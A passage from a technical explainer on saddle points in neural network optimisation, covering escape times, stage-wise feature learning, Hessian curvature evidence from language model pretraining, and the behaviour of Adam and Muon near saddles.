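Escape takes much longer if the loss falls only at third or higher order. Suppose that the loss near the saddle is −x^κ/κ in the downhill direction. Gradient flow then obeys dx/dt = x^(κ−1), which gives these times to get from δ₀ to 1:

| Order κ | Escape time | δ₀ = 0.01 | δ₀ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ln(1/δ₀) | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 1/δ₀ − 1 | 99 | 999 |
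| 4 | (1/δ₀² − 1)/2 | 5,000 | 500,000 |

Deep networks with small starting weights can stall at the saddle at the origin, where the first-order effect of the weights is a product over all the layers. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) analyses networks with one output and smooth activations such as tanh. If the first r layers start at a small scale ε and the rest at ordinary scale, the time to leave the saddle doesn't depend on ε for r = 1, grows like ln(1/ε) for r = 2, and grows like 1/ε^(r−2) for r ≥ 3. The total depth affects only the constants, so a 20-layer network in which only two layers start small escapes quickly. If four layers start small, reducing ε tenfold makes the escape take about 100 times as long.

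The theory requires the target to have some linear correlation with the inputs, and the escape time is inversely proportional to the strength of that correlation.

Anandkumar and Ge designed a method for escaping third-order saddles. When the gradient is small and no direction has significant negative curvature, the method examines the third derivatives in directions where the curvature is close to zero. Reversing a direction flips the sign of its third derivative, so if the third derivative is nonzero, it is negative in one of the two opposite directions. The method picks a random direction in which the third derivative is large enough and moves forward or backward along it, whichever lowers the loss.

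This works at the origin of ½(xyz − 1)² and for a missing component in a third-order tensor. It fails at the origin of x²y + y², where the function decreases only at fourth order, along a parabola. It also fails for the four-layer version of the first example, ½(wxyz − 1)², where the loss near the origin is about ½ − wxyz. The method is impractical for large models because a network with a million parameters has on the order of 10¹⁸ third derivatives.

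No similar trick works at fourth order. A quartic function has the same value at v and −v, so it can be nonzero without being negative anywhere. Deciding whether a general quartic function is ever negative is NP-hard, and Anandkumar and Ge's hardness result follows from this.

### Learning one feature at a time

Linear networks show most clearly how a run can pass a series of saddles. Let a two-layer linear network learn a matrix with singular values s₁ > s₂ > …, using uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. If all its weights start at a small size ε, the weights for component k grow like e^(s_k·t) and become large at about time ln(1/ε)/s_k. For singular values 3, 2 and 1, the times are:

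| Starting size ε | First component | Second component | Third component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| 0.000001 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 13.8 |

Smaller starting weights lengthen the plateaus but not the drops between them. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) describes the same pattern. With starting weights of size ρ, the network stays near each saddle for a time of order ln(1/ρ), then moves to the next in a time that doesn't depend on ρ. On successive plateaus, the network computes the best rank-one approximation, then the best rank-two approximation, and so on. These are the matrix-factorisation saddles that use only the leading components. Unlike the delays in Du and colleagues' chain, these delays don't compound, because the weaker components keep growing while the network learns the stronger ones.

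Zhang, Saxe and Latham extend this account to many architectures. Solutions of a network with few units reappear as saddles in a wider one, and the relationships that gradient flow preserves provide paths between these saddles. Training can leave a saddle where the network acts as if it had h units, follow a path where it acts as if it had h + 1, and approach the next saddle. In this process, linear networks gain rank, ReLU networks gain kinks, convolutional networks gain kernels and attention models gain heads.

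Zhang, Saxe and Latham identify two reasons why a training run would add only one unit's worth of complexity at a time. In linear networks, some directions in the data produce faster growth than others, so all the neurons turn towards the same direction. In models where a unit's output is quadratic in its incoming weights, units that start larger outgrow the rest. A simple version of this growth is du/dt = u². If two units start at 0.02 and 0.01, the first reaches 1 at time 49, while the second is still at about 0.02. Under exponential growth at equal rates, their ratio would have stayed at two to one.

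In these examples, the saddles that training runs visit mostly contain units that are zero, proportional to each other or linearly dependent, rather than exact copies of a neuron. Permutation symmetry still affects which unit learns which feature. If three of ten initially tiny neurons each learn a different feature, there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible assignments, and the random initialization determines which one occurs.

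Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, turn this picture into an algorithm for two-layer networks that start with small weights. It divides the neurons into active ones, which affect the output, and dormant ones, which are still close to zero. With H neurons, there are 2ᴴ such divisions, and a critical point of the network made of only the active neurons gives a critical point of the whole network. The algorithm then alternates between two steps:

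1. The active neurons stay fixed while each dormant neuron turns towards a direction that correlates with the remaining error. The stronger the correlation, the faster it grows. The first neuron to reach size 1 becomes active.
2. All the active neurons adjust together until the loss stops falling. This changes the remaining error, and the dormant neurons start again from the sizes and directions they have reached.

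The waiting times follow the formulas in the table of escape times, with κ equal to the lowest order at which a dormant neuron affects the loss. The algorithm predicts that networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, learn waves of different frequencies in order of decreasing strength. Kunin and colleagues prove that the algorithm matches gradient flow in the limit of tiny starting weights for diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own pair of weights, but a general proof is still missing.

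Other work finds similar stages in more realistic architectures. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) prove that the best direction for leaving the origin is close to rank one in the deeper layers. In layer ℓ, the largest singular value is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other, so at least twice as large in layer 16. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses a simple attention model. The first stage takes time of order ln(1/ε). During this stage, some of the model's weight matrices grow and approach rank one, while the query and key matrices, which determine where the model attends, stay tiny.

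The number of inputs can matter more than the size of the starting weights. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* conjectures that training time grows roughly as d^max(leap, 2), where d is the number of inputs and the leap is the largest number of new relevant inputs the network must discover at once. If each input is ±1, the target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap one because each term adds one input to those already found, while x₁x₂x₃ alone has leap three. With 1,000 inputs, the conjectured training time is on the order of a million for the first target and a billion for the second. The paper proves a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs, under further assumptions about how SGD runs.

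Networks don't always learn features one at a time. In Rawal and DeWeese's deep networks with one output, all the teacher's features contribute to a single growing signal, so the network leaves the first saddle once instead of once per feature. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes that formal results on saddle-to-saddle training cover linear networks and two-layer networks with particular data, and that proving deeper networks follow this pattern throughout training is an open problem.

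### Evidence from language models

It is much less clear that saddles slow the training of today's large models. One way to look for them is to measure curvature during training. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this at more than 3,000 points in the pretraining of language models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. They found negative curvature throughout. But after the warm-up period, when the learning rate gradually rises, the most negative eigenvalue was at most about a tenth the size of the largest positive one. These figures account for how the optimiser, AdamW, rescales each parameter.

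Negative curvature doesn't show that a run is near a saddle, because the gradient may be large. If the run is near one, strong negative curvature lets it escape quickly. Full-batch gradient descent often uses a step size close to the largest stable value, 2/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. At that step size, a displacement along a direction with negative curvature of magnitude λ/10 grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, or tenfold in about 13 steps. With a magnitude of λ/1,000, tenfold growth takes about 1,150 steps. These figures are only a rough guide to pretraining, which uses noisy gradients and momentum.

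Cai and colleagues also compared real training with a quadratic approximation of the loss. Along directions of negative curvature, the approximation predicts endless growth at any learning rate, yet real training stayed stable. So the curvature at one point does not reliably predict what happens further along, and training can keep encountering negative curvature without being stuck at any one saddle.

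The measurements don't all agree. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) reports large negative eigenvalues in an open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters, but the estimate comes from only ten steps of an iterative method, and the paper calls it indicative. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports negative eigenvalues about as large as the positive ones after allowing for Adam's rescaling, which is hard to reconcile with a ratio of one tenth. Cai and colleagues warn that the Hessian of a single batch exaggerates negative curvature, because its smallest eigenvalue is on average lower than the full-data Hessian's. It is unclear whether this explains the disagreement.

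Meterez and colleagues also ran a more direct test of whether negative curvature matters. They trained a language model with 150 million parameters, saved it after every tenth of the run, and continued from each saved point with a simplified loss that has no saddles. One version replaces the network with its linear approximation and keeps the original loss function. The other also replaces the loss function with a convex quadratic. The table shows how much further training each version predicted to within 10% of the true fall in loss, as a percentage of the full run. The maximum possible was 10%, and the figures are for batches of 64 sequences:

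| Share of training already complete | Linear network, original loss function | Quadratic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| 70% | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| 80% | 7.1% | 5.2% |
| 90% | 10.0% | 8.4% |

Late in training, a model without saddles predicts the loss well, so saddles are unlikely to limit progress at that stage. Saddles may matter early in training, when the model fails, but its failures don't prove this, because any rapid change in what the network computes would make an approximation around a fixed point fail.

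Progress can also be slow because most Hessian eigenvalues in trained networks are close to zero, and gradient descent moves slowly in the corresponding directions whether or not a saddle is nearby. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Arjevani (2026) traces this pattern to a nearby, more symmetric configuration whose Hessian has many repeated and zero eigenvalues. The symmetry involved goes beyond the symmetries of the weights, so the pattern isn't direct evidence of permutation saddles.

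Loss curves are also ambiguous evidence of saddles. Rawal and DeWeese cite reports of stepwise learning in image networks, including vision transformers, when researchers varied the size of the starting weights or a related setting. But Zhang, Saxe and Latham point out that the same architectures can train smoothly from a different initialization. A plateau can also come from a channel to infinity or a spurious minimum. A smooth curve doesn't rule out saddles either, because the individual drops blur together when a model learns thousands of features at slightly different times.

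### Adam and Muon near saddles

Optimisers that rescale the gradient can leave saddles faster. With a single parameter and no averaging over past gradients, Adam moves a fixed distance η downhill however small the gradient is. With η = 0.01, a displacement of 0.001 from the saddle grows to 1 in about 100 steps. Gradient descent takes 690 steps if the downward curvature γ is 1, and 69,000 if γ = 0.01. Noisy gradients reduce this advantage, because close to a saddle the noise can hide the downhill direction.

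Muon, a newer optimiser, applies a similar idea to whole weight matrices. It computes the usual update matrix and sets all its nonzero singular values to about 1, so that the weights move as far in weak directions as in strong ones. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) mentions DeepSeek-V4 among the language models trained with it. Muon still can't separate identical neurons, because identical rows of the update matrix stay identical.

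In matrix factorisation, Muon removes the sequence of plateaus. Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026) show in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* that Muon learns all the leading components at the same rate and finishes the smallest first. In a two-layer linear network, each layer's contribution to a component grows at a constant rate until the product of the two reaches the singular value s, which takes time proportional to √s. Gradient descent takes time proportional to 1/s. For singular values 9 and 1, Muon therefore takes three times as long to learn the larger component as the smaller one, whereas gradient descent takes nine times as long to learn the smaller one.

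Long, Gu and Xie argue in *Dimension-Free Saddle-Point Escape in Muon* (2026) that extremely flat saddles are the fundamental bottleneck in training large language models. They derive a bound on Muon's escape time that doesn't depend on the number of parameters, whereas they say the delay for optimisers such as AdamW is proportional to that number. This would help explain Muon's speed if large models spend much of their training near such saddles, but an escape bound alone can't establish that they do. Rhee and colleagues offer another possible explanation. In their problem, Muon doesn't diverge even when the learning rate exceeds the usual stability limit, so it can start with large steps and then shrink them quickly.

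Avoiding saddles can also change what a network learns. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network to map four items to four target vectors. It had seven input sources, each representing the items in its own way, and seven outputs, each with its own final layer but the same targets. The training data covered only 14 of the 49 source-output combinations. SGD learned a shared representation that also worked for the other 35. A simplified version of Muon fitted the training data equally well but did poorly on those 35.

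In another experiment, a network had to recognise handwritten digits in images where the position of one lit pixel also identified the digit. When the pixel was faint, SGD reached higher accuracy than Muon on images without it, because SGD learned to use the digit's shape before the pixel. When the pixel was bright enough, SGD learned to use the pixel first, and Muon was more accurate on those images without it.
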